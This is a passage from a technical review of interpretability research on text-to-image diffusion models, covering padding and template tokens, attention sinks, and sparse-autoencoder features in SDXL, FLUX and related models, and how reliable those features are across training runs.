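| The first fifth of the padding | 0.58 | 0.21 |
| The second fifth of the padding | 0.55 | 0.15 |
| Nothing | 0.46 | 0.10 |

The words alone matched the prompt as well as the full input, so most of the meaning remains in their positions. But the padding alone did much better than nothing. For "a cozy living room with a raccoon napping on the couch", the padding produced an image in a cosy style that otherwise matched the prompt poorly. For "two dogs writing poetry", it preserved several visual features but not the writing. The researchers suggest that FLUX uses padding for additional visual information.

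SDXL's text vectors stay fixed, so the researchers needed to replace the padding only once, before generation. They found that the model effectively ignores it. Images made from the end marker alone scored 0.30 for their match with the prompt, compared with 0.34 for the full input. Running the models without padding made little difference to SDXL, but FLUX often lost details. For "a boy visiting a zoo", FLUX without padding drew vague animal shapes, including a mixture of a giraffe and a horse.

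FLUX pads prompts to 512 positions by default, so a prompt of one invented word is almost entirely padding. A map of the word's own tokens would miss anything that FLUX had stored in the padding. If the word produced a bird, a researcher could repeat the replacement test with that prompt. If the bird appeared even without the word's own vectors, the word could still have produced it through the padding, as it could through the end markers in Stable Diffusion 1.4.

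### Removing the tokens that attract most attention

Attention sinks are tokens that receive a large share of attention whatever they contain. Wu and Summa (2026), in *Attention Sinks in Diffusion Transformers*, tested whether Stable Diffusion 3 depends on them. For each attention head and denoising step, they averaged the weight each token received from all positions and picked the token with the highest average. They then subtracted 10,000 from that token's attention scores before the softmax, which reduced its weights to nearly zero.

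They generated images for 553 prompts with and without the change, using the same seed for both versions. CLIP measured how well each image matched its prompt, with a typical score of about 0.33. HPS-v2, a model trained on human preferences, rated the images. LPIPS measured the visual difference between the two versions, where 0 means identical.

| What they suppressed in each head | Change in CLIP score | Change in HPS-v2 | LPIPS |
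|---|---|---|---|
| Top token in layer 12 | −0.0005 | +0.0003 | 0.189 |
| Top token in layers 6, 12 and 18 | +0.0009 | +0.0001 | 0.242 |
| Top five tokens in layer 12 | +0.0011 | −0.0020 | 0.314 |

The match with the prompt barely changed, even though the top token in layer 12 had received nearly 10 per cent of the attention. ImageReward, another model of human preferences, also showed no loss from removing one token. The pictures did change, however, and in a separate comparison on 64 prompts, removing the top token from all heads at once gave an LPIPS of 0.347, compared with 0.053 for a random token. Layout, viewpoint and style often shifted, but the requested object remained.

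Suppressing ten targeted tokens lowered the HPS-v2 score by 0.005 more than suppressing ten random ones, and with fifty tokens the gap was 0.020. The CLIP score, which measures how well an image matches its prompt, remained stable. A smaller test on SDXL's middle block also found no clear change in prompt match.

These results show that a token can receive a lot of attention in a layer even when the picture would match the prompt without it there. The model may still need the token, because other layers could read from it. CLIP scores can also miss errors in details such as colour or number, as Wu and Summa acknowledge.

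Wu and Summa classified 48,000 attention sinks in Stable Diffusion 3, and 47,999 of them were text tokens, mostly near the start of the text. They do not identify these tokens. The start marker is an obvious candidate, since it receives most of the attention in Stable Diffusion 1.5. But in a prompt containing only "apoploe", the word's pieces would come right after that marker and might attract attention because of their position. Testing random strings and ordinary words in the same position would show how much attention to expect there.

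A researcher could also suppress the invented word's tokens in every layer and count the birds that still appear in the images. CLIP would have to compare the images with "bird" instead of the prompt, because a score against "apoploe" would depend on how CLIP encodes that string.

### Template tokens in newer models

Several recent models use a large language model as their text encoder and wrap the user's prompt in a fixed chat template. The template adds tokens, such as one that marks where the user's message ends. Li, Li and colleagues (2026) studied these tokens, mainly in Alibaba's Qwen-Image, in *Text Template Tokens Are Implicit Semantic Registers in Diffusion Transformers*. On short prompts averaging eight tokens, 76 per cent of Qwen-Image's attention from image to text went to five template tokens. The template tokens' share was 92 per cent in FLUX.2, which keeps 33 of them, and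 67 per cent in Krea-2-Turbo. On prompts averaging 82 tokens, the share in Qwen-Image fell to 29 per cent, but each template token still received about seven times as much attention as a prompt token.

When the template tokens leave the text encoder, they contain little about the prompt. Li and colleagues swapped them between prompts, and the images still showed the object from the prompt that supplied the words. To trace what happens during generation, they ran a fast version of Qwen-Image for a single denoising step with the prompt "An apple", and blocked the template tokens from attending either to the prompt or to the image. The apple stayed largely intact when they blocked attention to the prompt, but disappeared when they blocked attention to the image in the first two layers.

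Li and colleagues conclude that the first layer passes the word's meaning to the image tokens, and that the template tokens get it from the image tokens in the second layer. Later layers can then get it from the template tokens. If this is right, an invented word could determine the object in the first layer and receive little attention afterwards. Summing its maps over all layers would then hide its role in the first.

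Li and colleagues also copied the queries, keys and values of individual attention heads from a run with "A banana" into the run with "An apple". When they started with the heads that attended least to the prompt, a banana appeared after they had copied about 18 per cent of the 1,440 heads, but starting with the heads that attended most didn't produce one. Because they also copied values for the image tokens, this result doesn't prove that the template tokens alone carry the object. Copying only the template tokens' values disrupted the apple but didn't produce a banana. They conclude that the image tokens and the prompt also carry part of the object's identity.

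Another test, by Li and colleagues, supports the separation between attention to a word and its effect. They switched off 288 heads during the last 80 per cent of the denoising steps and measured how often the images contained what the prompt asked for. Accuracy was 76.1 per cent with all heads active. It fell to 75.5 per cent without the heads that attended most to the prompt, 69.6 per cent without those that attended most to the template, and 51.3 per cent without a random selection. Removing the heads that would give the brightest maps for a word therefore had little effect on accuracy, at least after the early steps.

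This seems to conflict with Wu and Summa's finding that Stable Diffusion 3 doesn't need its sinks. However, the two studies used different models, and Stable Diffusion 3 has no chat template. Wu and Summa also suppressed a few tokens in one or three layers, while the apple disappeared only when Li and colleagues blocked a whole route through successive layers. A sink may therefore matter across the network even if it isn't needed in a particular layer.

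The format of a prompt can also change how much attention its words receive. *TSGate* (Zhang, Liu et al., 2026) examined diffusion transformers trained on captions with section headings. Heading markers and separators received more than 20 times as much attention as an average token. In three pairs of examples, prompts without these headings received much less attention from the image in the early denoising steps. A faint early map for "apoploe" might therefore reflect an unfamiliar prompt format rather than a weak association with birds. Using the same format for "apoploe", "bird" and several random strings would remove differences due to format.

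## Sparse autoencoders trained on SDXL Turbo and other U-Net models

A heat map shows where the image network used a word, while the activations at each image position contain information about what it was drawing there. In the middle blocks of SDXL, these activations are vectors of 1,280 numbers, which rarely have a clear meaning individually. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) rewrites each vector as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set. Many of these directions match recognisable things, such as sneakers, roof edges or tiger stripes.

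### Why single neurons are hard to read

A neuron is one number in a layer's output. Many neurons respond to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is superposition, the idea that a network represents more properties than it has neurons by giving each property its own direction in the vector space. The directions can't all be at right angles to each other, so properties that occur together interfere, but the interference stays small if only a few occur at once.

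There can be many such directions. Surkov and colleagues cite a theorem that a space of d dimensions contains at least exp(dε²/8) vectors of length 1, no two of which have a dot product above ε. For d = 1,280 and ε = 0.3, this minimum is about 1.8 million vectors.

Suppose a layer has two neurons but represents three things: "fence" as the direction (1, 0), "sky" as (0, 1) and "bird" as (0.6, 0.8). At a position showing a bird, the activation might be (3.0, 4.2). Both neurons are active, but neither alone indicates a bird, because the first is also active for fences and the second for sky.

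### How a sparse autoencoder works

An SAE has an encoder, which gives every direction a strength, and a decoder, which adds up the directions in proportion to their strengths. In the version that Surkov and colleagues use, the two parts are

s = ReLU(TopK(W_enc(h − b_pre) + b_act))

h′ = W_dec s + b_pre

- h is the activation and h′ its reconstruction.
- W_enc is a learned matrix with one row for each direction. Multiplying it by the activation gives each direction a score.
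- TopK keeps the k largest scores and sets the rest to zero. ReLU then sets any negative scores to zero. The result, s, holds the strengths.
- The columns of W_dec are the directions themselves.
- b_pre and b_act are learned offsets.

A feature is one of these directions together with its strength at each image position, and the full set of features is the SAE's dictionary.

In the two-neuron example, suppose the rows of W_enc are the three directions, the offsets are zero and k = 1. The scores for the activation (3.0, 4.2) are 3.0 for "fence", 4.2 for "sky" and 0.6 × 3.0 + 0.8 × 4.2 = 5.16 for "bird". TopK keeps only "bird", and the decoder returns 5.16 × (0.6, 0.8), or about (3.10, 4.13). The squared error is 0.0144. Keeping "sky" instead would give (0, 4.2) and a squared error of 9.

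The example assumes the directions are already known, but a real SAE has to learn them. Training adjusts both matrices to reduce the squared error ‖h − h′‖² over many millions of activations. It uses no labels, so a "bird" direction appears only if it helps reconstruct many activations from few features. Some features may stop being active during training, so the loss has a second, smaller term that makes these "dead" features help with the reconstruction. Surkov and colleagues found no dead features at the end of training.

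The usual measure of fit is explained variance:

1 − Σ‖h − h′‖² / Σ‖h − h̄‖²

where h̄ is the average activation. A perfect reconstruction scores 100 per cent, and always answering with the average scores 0.

### The SDXL Turbo dictionaries

Surkov and colleagues removed the updates of SDXL Turbo's eleven cross-attention blocks one at a time and compared the resulting images by eye, for prompts such as one about frogs sitting in a subway train. Removing any of four blocks changed the images most: down.2.1 in the shrinking half of the U-Net, mid.0 at its narrowest point, and up.0.0 and up.0.1 in the enlarging half.

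They trained a separate SAE for each of these blocks on its contribution to the residual stream (D_out − D_in). They ran 1.5 million captions from the LAION-COCO dataset through the model in a single denoising step. Each caption produced 16 × 16 vectors per block, so each SAE had 384 million training vectors. Each dictionary has 5,120 features, four times the vectors' 1,280 dimensions. The table shows explained variance for three values of k, the number of features that can be active at one image position.

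| Block | k = 5 | k = 10 | k = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| down.2.1 | 67.8% | 73.7% | 78.8% |
| mid.0 | 50.8% | 58.8% | 66.5% |
| up.0.0 | 57.2% | 64.2% | 70.6% |
| up.0.1 | 59.5% | 67.1% | 74.2% |

The dictionaries fit better as k rises, and the ones Surkov and colleagues consider their best use k = 160, about 3 per cent of the features. Most of their named examples come from earlier dictionaries with k = 10.

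Explained variance is a poor guide to how well an SAE preserves the image. At k = 10, the SAE for down.2.1 explains about three quarters of the variance, the most of the four blocks. Yet when Surkov and colleagues replaced each block's update with its SAE reconstruction, down.2.1 changed the images most, with an LPIPS distance of 0.258 compared with 0.145 for up.0.1.

The figures also differ between papers. *SharedSAE* (Lei and Yao, 2026) tested the published one-step dictionaries on 500 new prompts and found that they explained only 44 per cent of the variance in down.2.1 and 51 per cent on average. The two teams took their prompts from different caption collections, but that hardly seems enough to explain so large a gap. It is safer to compare figures within one paper than across papers.

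Surkov and colleagues next checked whether SAEs trained on one-step generation also work for multi-step generation. They generated 100 images with SDXL Turbo in four steps and with the original SDXL in its usual multi-step setting. Explained variance stayed high throughout, although the SAEs had never been trained on activations from the original SDXL. The features active at one step largely matched those active at the next, except at the beginning.

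This is useful because an invented word may behave differently in SDXL Turbo and SDXL, and one dictionary can describe both. But the comparison covers only neighbouring steps, so it could miss a slow drift in what a feature responds to. Some of the overlap is also expected. *Residualized Temporal Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Diffusion Models* (Yeung, Poduval and colleagues, 2026) reports that in Stable Diffusion 1.5, a linear formula predicts about two thirds of the variance in one block's activations from the activations ten steps earlier.

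### How specific and how sensitive the features are

A readable feature should be active in images that have something in common. For each feature, Surkov and colleagues took the 5 per cent of images that activated it most, drew ten at random and calculated their average similarity using CLIP. They did the same for neurons.

| Block | SAE features | Neurons |
|---|---|---|
| down.2.1 | 0.76 | 0.65 |
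| mid.0 | 0.70 | 0.67 |
| up.0.0 | 0.74 | 0.67 |
| up.0.1 | 0.73 | 0.66 |

Random images scored 0.57, and images made from the same prompt scored 0.89. In down.2.1, directions from principal component analysis, which finds the main directions of variation, scored between 0.58 and 0.66. The SAE features are clearly more specific than the alternatives in three blocks, but in mid.0 their lead over neurons is small.

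The results are weaker for sensitivity, the reverse property, which means that a feature is active whenever the thing it stands for is present. For each feature in down.2.1, Surkov and colleagues wrote down what it seemed to represent, found the 100 captions closest to that description, and generated images from them. On average, the feature was active somewhere in 60 per cent of the images, compared with 6 per cent for a random baseline, and it covered more than a tenth of the picture in 40 per cent of them. Features varied widely, and some of the misses may come from poor descriptions or from images that didn't follow the caption.

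An inactive "bird" feature is therefore weak evidence that the model doesn't associate an invented word with birds. Someone testing "apoploe" would first need to know how often the feature is active for the prompt "bird".

### How a feature gets its name

Each feature is a numbered direction with no label, so researchers have to work out what it represents. The basic method is to rank images by the feature's average strength and inspect the top ones, overlaid with a map of where the feature was active. Surkov and colleagues automated this for down.2.1. They showed GPT-4o some unrelated images, a series with increasing activation, and the five strongest examples, along with copies with the inactive regions hidden. GPT-4o then wrote a caption of at most 15 words for the feature.

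Some captions are precise, such as "Yarn and Knitting Textiles" for feature 5119, while others are vague, such as "Concept of containment or organized enclosure" for feature 5110. The captions' average CLIP similarity to the features' top images was 0.21, compared with 0.12 for random images and 0.25 for images generated directly from the captions, so most captions fit reasonably well. In the other three blocks, the features have subtler effects and the captions were unsatisfactory.

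Even a good label for a feature is only one of several that would fit. GPT-4o labelled feature 1 "Luxury kitchen interiors and designs", while Surkov and colleagues call it "kitchen tables" in the slides for their talk. One of the images that strongly activated it came from the caption "An unfinished bar with stools and a wood counter", which describes neither luxury nor a kitchen. GPT-4o labelled feature 2 "Architectural Landmarks and Monumental Buildings", but both of its printed examples are captioned as the Taj Mahal, so "white marble" might fit as well. A feature labelled "bird" could similarly respond to feathers, small animals on branches, or pictures in the style of a field guide.

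Goodfire, an interpretability company, names features differently in *Painting with concepts using diffusion model latents*. It trained its own SAE on down.2.1, with 10,240 features and an average of 10 active at each position. For each feature, it generated three images by pushing the model towards that feature with an empty prompt, and had Claude 3.7 Sonnet label them. The labels therefore describe what a feature produces, not the images in which it normally occurs.

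That method failed for features that represent a position, such as feature 770, which is active only in the corners of images, and feature 6214, which is active along the top edge. A picture can't easily show "top edge" on its own, and Goodfire reports that the labels for such features are often misleading. The features themselves are probably genuine, because Surkov and colleagues could predict location from the activations entering the four blocks with 96 to 99 per cent accuracy, even though SDXL Turbo has no built-in encoding of position.

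Goodfire's dictionary also has more specific features for some concepts than for others. It has features for Edvard Munch's *The Scream*, the Bitcoin logo and Buzz Lightyear. But when a prompt names a particular person, down.2.1 mostly uses generic face features, and later blocks fill in the likeness. No single feature represents a cat's head. Goodfire lists nine features that cover parts and styles of it, such as cat eyes and the fur around a cat's face. To get a usable "cat head", Goodfire groups features that occur together in an image. Painting with only the strongest feature in that group produced a different creature.

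A search for a single "bird" feature may therefore find nothing even when the model is drawing a bird. A better test would compare all the features active for "apoploe" with all those active for "bird".

### What the four blocks seem to do

Surkov and colleagues hypothesise that down.2.1 sets the overall composition, up.0.0 adds local details, and up.0.1 fills in colour, texture and style. SDXL users had already nicknamed down.2.1 the "composition" block and up.0.1 the "style" block. The role of mid.0 is less clear, but its features often concern relations or positions, such as the lower right part of a face.

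In one example, Surkov and colleagues used a prompt for a film-like picture of a sloth professor in a tuxedo at a barbecue. In down.2.1, several of the most active features match phrases in the prompt, including one for the sloth, two for the tuxedo and others for the party. In up.0.0, the features correspond to smaller parts, such as jacket buttons, collars and the animal's lower jaw. Those in up.0.1 correspond mostly to light, shadow and hair texture, which are hard to match to any phrase.

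Some measurements support this. Regions that activate an up.0.1 feature are more uniform in colour, with an average distance of 73.8 from the feature's mean colour, compared with 85 to 86 for the other blocks. The spread between features is about 15 to 20, so this is only a tendency. In a benchmark of edits made by switching features on and off, most of the features for changing colour, material and style came from up.0.1. Few came from down.2.1, which surprised Surkov and colleagues because that block determines composition.

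For an invented noun, down.2.1 is the natural place to start because its features are the easiest to relate to words. But a string that affects only the look of the picture might not show up there.

### Following features through the denoising steps

A dictionary trained on one step can't show how a picture's contents develop. Tinaz, Fabian and Soltanolkotabi (2025) studied this in Stable Diffusion 1.4 in *Emergence and Evolution of Interpretable Concepts in Diffusion Models*, using 50 denoising steps and a guidance scale of 7.5. They recorded activations from three blocks at the first, middle and last steps for 200,000 LAION-COCO captions. Guidance requires one pass with the prompt and one with an empty prompt, and they trained a separate SAE for every combination of block, step and pass.

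Tinaz and colleagues named features without a language model. They generated images from 40,000 further captions and used vision programs to identify and outline the objects in each image. A feature got an object's name if its active region overlapped the object's outline by more than 50 per cent. A feature could collect several names, which they summarised by averaging the names' word embeddings, vectors that are close together for words with related meanings.

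The named features can then predict where an object will appear before the picture exists:

1. Take the activations at one denoising step and find the most active features at each image position.
2. Give each position the average word embedding of those features.
3. Compare each position with the embedding of a noun from the prompt, such as "church".
4. Mark the positions where the similarity is above a threshold, and compare the result with the church's outline in the finished picture.

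Tinaz and colleagues tested this on 5,000 new captions. At the first step, predictions from the narrowest block's features overlapped the final outlines by about 26 per cent on average, even though the model's estimate of the picture still showed nothing recognizable. The predictions had improved considerably by the middle step and changed little after that. Some of the later changes were refinements. For example, one mask for "church" covered the whole building at the middle step but left out the doors and windows at the last, probably because more specific features had replaced the general ones there.

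An overlap of 26 per cent is modest, given that marking the entire image scored about 20 per cent in Tang and colleagues' test of heat maps, though on different pictures. Features from the empty-prompt pass also predicted the layout at the first step, when that pass had only random noise to work from, though less accurately. Part of the predictive accuracy must therefore come from the noise itself or from general tendencies, such as the main object being near the centre.

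Tinaz and colleagues also tested whether the features affect the image. They tried to move ten objects, including a bird, by strengthening each object's features in one quarter of the image and removing them elsewhere. Using 1,000 prompts, they also tried to change the style by adding a feature for cartoons, beach scenes or paintings across the whole image.

| Stage | Object in the chosen quarter | Style edit succeeded | Change to the image (LPIPS) |
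|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 80% | 69% | 0.653 |
| Middle | 35% | 93% | 0.385 |
| Final | 23% | 78% | 0.114 |

An object would land in the right quarter 25 per cent of the time by chance, so only the early edits clearly worked. A style edit counted as a success if it raised the picture's CLIP similarity to the target at all. Because even a tiny rise counted, the size of the rise separates the stages better. It was 0.021 in the middle, 0.007 early and 0.006 at the end. Early style edits mostly rearranged the scene without giving it the intended look.

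The comparison between stages isn't entirely fair, because the push used to move objects was ten times stronger in the early stage than in the middle. But the middle-stage edits already distorted the pictures, so a stronger push would probably not have helped. The results also agree with Yi and colleagues' finding that the prompt affects a picture's shape mostly in the early steps. If an invented word determines what object appears, its influence should be visible in the features by then.

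SAEs fit the later diffusion steps less well. With k = 20, explained variance in the downsampling half of the network fell from 60.5 per cent at the first step to 44.8 per cent at the last, even though each step had its own SAE. Tinaz and colleagues also found features that are active only at the corners or edges of pictures. They suspect that the SAE uses these as filler when it can't find k meaningful features. Goodfire's explanation, that the model represents position, seems better supported for SDXL Turbo, but both could be true.

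### Dictionaries that span the whole process

Each SAE has its own feature numbering, so feature 1722 at the middle step has no fixed relation to feature 1722 at the last. To find features they could follow from start to finish, Yeung and colleagues recorded activations from the middle block of Stable Diffusion 1.5 at six points during generation and treated the six activations at each image position as a single trajectory.

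Training an SAE on whole trajectories has a drawback. Once a bird is in the picture, it stays there, so most of each activation repeats the previous one and the SAE uses up its features on what hasn't changed. Yeung and colleagues therefore fitted a linear formula that predicts each activation from the one before, and subtracted the prediction:

r_i = a_i − (W_i a_{i−1} + b_i)

Here a_i is the activation at point i, W_i and b_i are the parameters of the fitted formula, and r_i is the part of the activation that the formula fails to predict. Suppose the strength of a bird direction at five successive points is 0, 0, 10, 9 and 8.1, and the formula multiplies each value by 0.9 to predict the next. The four remainders are 0, 10, 0 and 0, so the only nonzero remainder is at the point where the bird direction first becomes active. The SAE learns from the first activation and the remainders. Yeung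 and colleagues call this method a residualized temporal SAE.

They compared the residualized SAE with one trained on the unaltered trajectories. The residualized SAE explained less of the original activations (47 per cent versus 58 per cent) but more of the changes (31 per cent versus 18 per cent). In 64 per cent of its features, at least three fifths of the change fell in a single interval, compared with 4 per cent for the other SAE.

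To test this timing, they switched the prompt partway through generation, for example from a cat to a tiger. They used 290 pairs of prompts and four switching points. For each switch, they took the five features whose strengths had changed most and noted when those features act. The residualized SAE identified the right point in 60 per cent of cases. The SAE trained on unaltered trajectories scored 25 per cent, which is chance, because it assigned nearly every change to the first interval. As a check, they used the second prompt from the beginning, and the residualized SAE correctly placed the change in the first interval for 260 of the 290 pairs.

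Separate SAEs for each step can locate a switch better than the residualized SAE when a classifier uses all their features (63 per cent compared with 45), but nobody can follow one of their features from step to step. Yeung and colleagues studied only one block of Stable Diffusion under one schedule of steps, and they leave open what the features mean and whether the features cause the changes.

Researchers could use the method to compare when a bird appears in the image for "apoploe" and for "bird". If it appears later for the invented word, that would suggest that the model produces the bird differently, perhaps by building on a vague shape that the early steps happened to produce.

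Lei and Yao's SharedSAE is a single dictionary of 10,240 features, trained on the same four blocks of SDXL across all 50 steps, with small adjustments for each block and step. It explained 60 per cent of the variance on average. They measured 51 per cent for the one-step dictionaries, but the two figures aren't directly comparable because each comes from the dictionary's own model and number of steps. Because each feature has the same number in every block, they could see activity for a concept move from down.2.1 towards the later blocks as denoising proceeded.

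They also checked whether the same features stand out for a concept across different seeds. For each seed, they listed the ten features that differed most between prompts with and without the concept. About seven of the ten were the same across seeds for SharedSAE, and eight or nine for the one-step dictionaries. These were familiar concepts, so a list for an invented word should come from many seeds.

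### Features follow the picture, not the word

All of these SAEs take their input from image positions, not prompt tokens, so a "bird" feature can be active whenever the model is drawing a bird, whatever word led to it.

Surkov and colleagues identify feature 1 in up.0.0 as a feature for roof edges. It is strongly active for a caption about a birdhouse with a brown roof, but also for "The garage is white with red shutters", which doesn't mention a roof. Feature 4955 in up.0.1 is active both for an African wild dog lying in the grass and for a woman in a leopard-print top. The captions describe different subjects, but both pictures presumably contain a spotted pattern.

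The empty-prompt pass in Tinaz and colleagues' experiment is stronger evidence. That pass receives no words, yet its features locate the objects in the picture, and do so more accurately as denoising proceeds. After the first step, the partly denoised picture already contains the effects of the prompt, and the features respond to what is in the picture.

If "Apoploe vesrreaitais" produced birds in SDXL, finding active bird features would therefore add little to what the picture already shows. The features would be active whether the model had learned a meaning for the string, the text encoder had blended fragments of Latin names, or another word in the prompt had produced the bird. Surkov and colleagues host a public demo that shows the active features for any prompt, but seeing bird features there wouldn't be enough to tell which explanation is right.

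The first denoising step is more informative because the image is still pure noise, with no bird for the features to respond to. If bird features were active at that step across many seeds, and more often than for random strings, the association must have come from the prompt. This result would not show whether it came from the whole string or from its pieces.

An SAE can also miss what is unusual about an invented word. These dictionaries come from captions of ordinary things such as kitchens, handbags and football players. If a string such as "snudgeoid" produced something with no counterpart in those captions, the SAE would have to approximate it with features for robots and toys, or leave it in the unexplained part of the activation. Comparing explained variance for that picture and for ordinary ones would show whether the active features leave out more than usual.

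## Sparse autoencoders on diffusion transformers, and how reliable their features are

SAEs trained on diffusion transformers yield features as recognisable as those from U-Nets, including ones for hats, faces and beaks. We can be less sure that these features are the model's own units. If a second SAE trained on the same activations had no bird feature, a bird feature active for "apoploe" in the first would be weaker evidence about the model than it seems.

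### Dictionaries for FLUX

In *Interpreting Large Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Dictionary Learning*, Shabalin, Kharlapenko and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on FLUX-schnell. They recorded the residual stream at the image positions, mostly at layer 18 of the blocks with separate matrices for text and image, which is about halfway through the model by parameter count. They generated each picture in a single step, so the image input was pure noise. This is the most informative stage for studying an invented word.

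In Shabalin and colleagues' first attempts, more than 99 per cent of the SAE features were dead (almost never active), although the SAEs still explained over 60 per cent of the variance. The likely reason is that a few dozen directions contain most of the variation in FLUX's activations. Suppose one direction, perhaps for position in the image, has a variance of 10,000, and a "bird" direction has a variance of 1. An SAE that reconstructs the first perfectly and leaves out the second explains 99.99 per cent of the variance without any feature for birds. The researchers therefore rescaled the activations before training so that every direction had the same variance, and the share of dead features fell below 30 per cent.

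To name the features, they gave Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash the images that most activated each feature, with the active regions painted blue, and asked it to describe the common pattern. They then showed Gemini one image at a time and asked whether the description fitted. They did this for an SAE with 64,000 features, for the model's own neurons, and for a dictionary built with inference-time decomposition of activations (ITDA).

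ITDA builds its dictionary from actual activations instead of learning directions. It goes through a set of activations and adds one to the dictionary whenever the existing entries reconstruct it poorly. Researchers can trace each entry back to a place in an image because it is an actual activation. A search procedure replaces the SAE's encoder and describes a new activation by picking a few entries and their strengths.

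ITDA generally reconstructed activations better than SAEs of similar size, and its descriptions scored about as well. Most neurons scored lower, although a few scored extremely well. Shabalin and colleagues found that the SAE's features tended to represent objects such as hats and faces, while ITDA's tended to represent colours, textures and regions. Two dictionaries for the same layer can therefore have quite different features and get similar scores.

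They also steered FLUX by adding a feature's direction to part of the image during the first five of seven steps. This often produced what the feature's top images showed, but only when the prompt was related to the feature. An anime-style feature changed the image for the prompt "A cartoon" but not for "A person". Subtracting a feature sometimes worked too, though it might remove only small details.

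### One dictionary for all denoising steps

*TIDE* extends the method to the later denoising steps, using PixArt-α, an earlier diffusion transformer with 28 layers. Activations change as the noise decreases, so a single SAE has to fit very different inputs. *TIDE* adjusts each activation before encoding it:

x_mod = x · (1 + scale) + shift

The scale and shift depend on the denoising step, and their starting values come from PixArt's adjustment for the noise level. If activations at a noisy step were twice as large as at a later one, a scale of −0.5 would halve them to match. One dictionary can then cover the whole denoising process, whereas Tinaz and colleagues needed a new one for each step they studied.

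The improvement is small. On new images, the mean squared error fell from 0.0126 for a plain SAE to 0.0102, and the cosine similarity between activations and their reconstructions rose from 0.962 to 0.964. (Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles.) A simpler change, training the plain SAE on a random sixteenth of the image positions, raised the similarity more, from 0.935 to 0.962.

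*TIDE*'s training loss also penalises differences between neighbouring steps, so a feature that stays active from step to step may do so partly because of this penalty.

To show what the dictionary contains, the researchers collected 1,000 images of a known concept, averaged their features, and marked the image positions that best matched the average. They report matches for shadows, near and far objects, Rococo buildings and an eagle's beak. Researchers can use this search to find a pattern for a familiar concept, but not to learn what an unfamiliar string means. The search also matches an average over many features, so it doesn't show that a single feature stands for "eagle".

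### Good reconstruction with few features

The dead features found on FLUX raise the question of how often an SAE has high explained variance even though nearly all its features are dead. *D-Scope* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained 150 SAEs on two one-step diffusion transformers, SANA-Sprint and Nitro-1-PixArt, covering five layers of each with three types of SAE and five ways of preparing the input. Every SAE had 18,432 features, 16 times the length of the activations.

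The SAE types differ in how they keep most features at zero. TopK, also used for SDXL Turbo, has k = 64 here. L1 penalizes the sum of all feature strengths in the training loss. JumpReLU learns a threshold for each feature and sets the feature to zero when its strength is below that threshold.

One option for the input was to leave the activations unchanged. Two others, called centring, initialised the SAE's learned offset to the mean or geometric median of the activations instead of zero. The last two rescaled the activations, either each activation separately (LayerNorm) or all by the same number (RMS).

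Besides explained variance, Xu and colleagues measured the share of features that had been active during the last 256,000 training activations. They also sampled 184 features from each dictionary and counted those active in at least 64 of 1,000 new images, because they considered 64 images enough visual evidence to interpret a feature. The table gives some of their results.

| Generator and layer | SAE type | Offset starts at | Explained variance | Features used | Features with enough images |
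|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nitro, layer 2 | TopK | zero | 99.97% | 1.5% | 0.5% |
| Nitro, layer 14 | TopK | zero | 97.21% | 65.5% | 39.7% |
| Nitro, layer 14 | TopK | mean | 97.31% | 95.5% | 52.2% |
| Nitro, layer 26 | TopK | mean | 94.50% | 100.0% | 99.5% |
| Nitro, layer 26 | L1 | mean | 88.62% | 59.5% | 58.2% |
| Nitro, layer 26 | JumpReLU | mean | 96.14% | 5.6% | 4.3% |
| SANA, layer 2 | TopK | mean | 99.58% | 35.0% | 18.5% |
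| SANA, layer 2 | TopK | geometric median | 99.58% | 97.9% | 47.3% |

The SAE in the first row reconstructs activations almost perfectly with about 280 of its 18,432 features (1.5 per cent). Only one of the 184 sampled features was active in enough images. A few dominant directions may be responsible, as in FLUX. LayerNorm and RMS scaling barely helped at this layer (1.8 and 1.7 per cent of features used), perhaps because neither evens out the variance of separate directions. Shabalin and colleagues used scaling that does, but *D-Scope* didn't test that kind.

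Choosing a dictionary by explained variance alone would often select the one with fewer usable features. In all 30 matched comparisons, the SAE for layer 26 explained less variance than the one for layer 2 but used more of its features. At Nitro's layer 26, the JumpReLU SAE explained more variance than the TopK SAE while using far fewer features overall. However, it had an average of 144 features active at each position, compared with TopK's 64, which gave it an advantage in explained variance.

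The 64-image requirement is strict for rare subjects. A good eagle feature would fail if only 20 of the 1,000 images contained eagles. Xu and colleagues used 10,000 images for the layer-14 dictionaries, and 41.3 per cent of their features were active in at least 64 of those images. Unused features are another reason not to conclude much from an inactive "bird" feature.

The last two rows of the table differ only in where the offset started. Both SAEs explain the same share of the variance, but one uses nearly three times as many features as the other. Xu and colleagues trained each SAE only once, so the difference may be due to the starting offset or partly to chance.

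### Training the same SAE twice

Lei and Yao found that about seven of a concept's ten top features recurred across pictures generated from different seeds, but they used a single SAE for the comparison. SAE training has its own seed, which sets the initial random values in the SAE's matrices, and an SAE trained from a different seed might not contain those features at all.

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested this on language models. They trained two SAEs with about 33,000 features each on one layer of Pythia 160M, using the same text in the same order but different seeds. Because the numbering of features is arbitrary, they used an algorithm that pairs every feature in one SAE with a feature in the other to maximize the average cosine similarity. They made one pairing from the encoder's directions and another from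 the decoder's. They counted a feature as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner, with a similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

Only 42 per cent of the features were shared. For SAEs with 131,000 features on the larger Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30 per cent. The similarity threshold of 0.7 isn't especially strict, since it allows two directions to be about 46 degrees apart. Even among nine SAEs trained on Pythia with different seeds, about 35 per cent of an average SAE's features appeared in none of the other eight.

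Many of the unshared features were easy to describe. One was active for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description predicted its activity well. The feature paired with it in the other SAE had a similarity of only 0.10 and responded to fragments inside longer words. So a clear description doesn't guarantee that the same feature would appear in another SAE.

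Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, got a more favourable result with 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2. They took a feature from one SAE and counted how many of the others had a decoder direction with a similarity of at least 0.7. About 52 per cent of features reappeared in at least 95 per cent of the other SAEs, and about 10 per cent reappeared in at most 5 per cent of them. With ten times as much training, about 8 per cent of features were still unstable. Their matching rule is looser than Paulo and Belrose's because it ignores the encoder, which may explain some of the difference between the two results.

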